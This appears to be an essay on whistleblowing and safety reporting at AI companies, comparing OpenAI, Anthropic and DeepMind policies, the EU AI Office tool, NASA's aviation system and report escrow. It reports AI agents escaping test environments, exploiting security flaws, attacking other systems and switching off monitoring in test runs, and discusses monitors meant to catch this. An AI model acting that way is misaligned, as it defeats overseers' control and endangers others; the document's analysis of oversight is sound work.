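Finally, before a company dismisses an employee who has raised a safety concern, somebody outside the company should review the decision. The reviewer would compare her case with those of employees who broke the same rule but had not complained. Outsiders lack these records in nearly all the disputes at OpenAI and Google. The review should take no more than two or three weeks. The company could cut off her access on the first day and suspend her on full pay, which costs little compared with a lawsuit. If the reviewer then finds that she took the model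 weights, the delay will have done no harm, because she had no access during the review.

OpenAI's published rules give some support to its complaint about Korbak's use of Signal. In January, months before he wrote to an outside researcher on the app, the company listed "using non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct. However, the policy does not name the approved channels or explain how staff should communicate with an outside investigator, which was Korbak's job.

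### The companies' published policies

People usually raise a problem internally first. *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, a campaign statement, cites SEC figures showing that three-quarters of the agency's whistleblower award winners had first tried to get the problem fixed inside their organisation. The figure covers only people whose tips succeeded, but those people had good evidence and still needed the regulator.

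In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called OpenAI's policy on raising concerns the most comprehensive published by any leading AI developer. AIWI had evaluated the 2024 version with outside experts and sent its findings to OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI promises that staff may report to regulators or Congress without telling the company first, which answers one of the questions Senator Grassley asked in 2024. It also says it cannot see the metadata that would identify someone who reports anonymously.

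OpenAI's next steps depend on how it classifies the report. For misconduct, the company aims to reply within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It checks for conflicts of interest, gathers documents, and interviews people. In cases of possible retaliation, it may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

For an "AI safety concern", OpenAI's compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people have made, or are making, the decision with enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for this and states that the process "is not considered a formal investigation".

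OpenAI argues that safety questions require a lot of context and that reasonable people disagree about them. This is true of many questions, such as how long to test a model before release, but Ruth's report is about facts. At OpenAI, she would do better to call it misconduct (a misleading public statement that may break SB 53) than a safety concern, even though the evidence would be the same. A company could stop the label from mattering by investigating any report that somebody hid, changed or misdescribed a test result.

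In November 2025 Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy, though it had named three channels for safety concerns, according to *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The next month Anthropic released its rules for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) stresses that these rules are limited in scope. An employee who thinks the company is breaking its safety policy can use them, but one who thinks the policy itself permits something dangerous may not be able to. One advantage of this limit is that a reviewer can check conduct against a written commitment more easily than settle an argument about how much risk is acceptable.

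Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in November 2025. In survey answers collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), it pointed to Google's public code of conduct and to unpublished internal policies. A general code may protect reporters well, but outsiders can't tell from it who at DeepMind would examine a disputed test.

A company might keep its whistleblowing policy private because the policy describes how security teams work, though it could remove those details. Drew reports in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that an unnamed AI company responded to a campaign for companies to publish these policies with a cease-and-desist letter. Publishing a policy doesn't prove that it works, so AIWI also tracks whether companies publish the outcomes of the reports they received.

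### The EU AI Office's reporting tool

At the end of November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an online channel for insiders. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets the office ask them follow-up questions and update them on the case (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

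Judging by their web addresses, the AI Office's tool and OpenAI's Integrity Line run on the same brand of reporting software, so anonymous messaging is easy to buy. The main difference is who reads the messages. The AI Office does not depend on the company's revenue, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines.

Members of the public have a separate complaints tool, which requires a name and contact details (European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*). The office can check afterwards whether an anonymous reporter's account makes sense, but it can't easily check that she works where she claims. A rival pretending to be an employee could waste much of its time.

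The whistleblower tool also accepts supporting documents, which departs from the principle of leaving evidence in place. An employee might upload a restricted design to prove a small point, and a server holding such files from many developers would be an attractive target for spies. The AI Office could reduce the risk by first asking for each document's title and location, and accepting a copy only if the reporter had reason to fear that someone would destroy the original.

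The tool offered confidentiality from its launch, but full legal protection against retaliation began eight months later, on 2 August 2026 (Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025)). People who used it before then had to rely mostly on not being identified.

### How pilots report mistakes to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early because its crew misunderstood an instruction. It hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

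The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA knows a lot about flying and has no power to punish pilots.

A pilot who files a report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System writes her name on a detachable strip of the form so that analysts can phone her with questions. They then remove her name from the report and send back the strip as a receipt. NASA warns the authorities about urgent hazards and publishes the anonymised reports in a database. If the FAA later finds that she broke a rule, it normally waives the penalty, provided that she reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and had no other violation in the previous five years. Accidents and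 crimes are excluded.

An AI company could copy the waiver. An engineer who accidentally left a test environment open to the internet might report it the same day if she knew she would not lose her job over it. Ruth could report the bad test runs without worrying that the company would punish her for looking in another team's folder. The waiver should not cover deliberate theft, because somebody could then steal a model and avoid punishment by reporting it.

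The rest of the aviation system would be harder to copy. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, so removing the name from a report usually hides its author. But if a similar program for AI published that a model had switched off its monitoring in 14 of 200 runs, everyone on the testing team would recognize the test. NASA also doesn't investigate whether each report is true, and the FAA's waiver doesn't stop an airline from disciplining its own pilot.

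But AI developers have much the same problem as United and TWA. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems, according to a New York Times report that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. A neutral body could tell all the developers how such an escape happened without naming the company or revealing its design.

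### Holding a report until someone else comes forward

Some people would report a problem only if they knew they were not alone. *Information Escrows* (2012), by Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, proposes with sexual harassment in mind that an intermediary hold an allegation and release it only if somebody else makes a matching one. Callisto, a non-profit, built such a system for sexual assault survivors at American universities. In a later design, its engineers encrypted the entries so that even Callisto could not read them until two people had named the same attacker.

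For AI safety reports, escrow helps only when enough people have seen the danger. The table below compares ordinary reporting with an escrow that needs two matching reports. It assumes that each witness decides independently. The reporting rates are invented, with 20% of witnesses reporting normally and 60% using an escrow because it feels safer.

| Witnesses | Chance that a normal report arrives | Chance that the escrow releases a report |
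|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 36% | 36% |
| 5 | 67% | 91% |

Escrow is clearly better when a problem has five witnesses, but it is useless when there is only one, however safe she feels, because nobody else can file a matching report. A strictly compartmented company may have only one witness. A woman who reports harassment may accept waiting a year for a match, but a model with a safety problem could be on sale by then. An AI developer could release every escrowed report after, say, 14 days, with the reporter's consent, and release it immediately if somebody else reported the same problem sooner.

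Safety reports are also harder to match than reports that name an attacker, because two engineers may describe the same fault in different words. The reports would need a standard detail to match on, such as the model's version number or the name of the test.

| System | Who reads the report | Does the reader know the reporter's name? | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Integrity Line | Its compliance team | Not if she stays anonymous | Refer the matter to investigators, executives or the board |
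| EU AI Office's tool | The regulator | Not if she stays anonymous | Demand documents, test models, impose fines |
| NASA's system | NASA's analysts | Yes, until they remove it | Warn others |
| Escrow | Nobody, until a match | Depends on the design | Pass on the matching reports |

### Identifiable reporters, captured channels and false reports

Anonymity software can't hide Ruth if only six people ever opened the folder. Omar could give her some cover by also inspecting test reports at random. If he inspected 20 random reports each quarter and one more because of a tip, only about one inspection in 21 would come from a tip. A manager who buried a result will still suspect a tip, but he can't be sure, and he would find it harder to justify searching for the reporter. Random inspections might also find the result before anyone has to report it.

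Managers can gain control of a reporting channel without breaking any rule. They may set the reviewer's pay, choose his successor or keep him out of a compartment. Even ordinary consultation with managers can weaken him. OpenAI's misconduct investigators take their findings to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome", which is sensible for deciding discipline but bad if that manager wanted a different finding. When Sandra Black was dismissed at Savannah River, employees quickly stopped trusting the program she managed. Omar's company could require its board to notify the regulator whenever it dismisses him or refuses him access, so that he does not have to blow the whistle himself.

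Many reports will be wrong. Suppose Omar receives 60 a year, 50 of them mistaken, and spends two days on each mistaken one. That takes 100 working days, which is a lot for one reviewer but very little for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Asking for proof at the start would save time, but it would also encourage people to copy files. A few reporters will lie, and OpenAI reasonably refuses to protect reports that the sender knows to be false. The company should have to prove that the sender knew, because Ruth can't find out why somebody marked the test invalid until after she has reported it.

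An employee who has stolen secrets may file a safety report to protect himself. The reviewer can examine the report and the theft separately. If an employee downloaded the model's code in March and reported a safety problem in April, the problem may well be real, and the company can still dismiss him for the download.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The hardest failure to prevent is when the right people receive a warning and don't act on it. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives a warning, and the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly. DT Next reports that, according to the workers, OpenAI introduced no further security measures. Employees also said that colleagues had asked for months about monitoring and about flaws in everyday safety software, and that managers dismissed them or acted too slowly. An OpenAI spokesman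 said the company took such reports seriously and had internal channels for them.

A better reporting form would not have helped these two, because the executives had read and understood the warning. OpenAI's process for safety concerns might not have helped either. The compliance team would have asked whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. The executives were presumably the right people, and the emails had given them information, so the team could have closed the case correctly under its own rules.

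OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, some of them weeks before the attack (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). Staff had warned managers and the board about weak internal security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, which relays an NDTV report based on five unnamed sources. The staff worried that anyone with access to the company's source code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it kept its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores.

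Outsiders had similar trouble. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT logs on a compromised device. The report sat in OpenAI's official program until one of the foundation's analysts bypassed the program by contacting friends at the company and the head of security, who responded quickly.

It is uncertain whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October that its new monitors raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. The company ran this test itself, on monitors it had built after the attack, so it knew what they needed to catch. But if the result is even roughly right, the monitoring the two employees had asked for could have given OpenAI a day to stop its agents.

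In its lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict controls (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major developer has found. Even if that complaint is fair, it does not explain the executives' reply to their own staff.

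In fairness to the executives, the warning that came before the disaster is easy to pick out now, but executives at a company like OpenAI probably receive many warnings, and most will not be followed by a disaster. Outsiders don't know how many other requests for slower tests these executives had received that spring, or how many they had granted. If they paused for every request, they might never finish a test.

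The company could still have required its executives to answer warnings properly. When an executive rejects a warning about a test, she could sign a short statement of the risk she accepts, her reason and the date when she will reconsider. The reviewer would send it to the board's safety committee, which could overrule her before the test begins. For the most serious warnings, the reviewer could also be allowed to stop a test for two days while the committee reads the statement. If he did this ten times a year and was wrong every time, the company would lose at most 20 days of testing. By comparison, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack.
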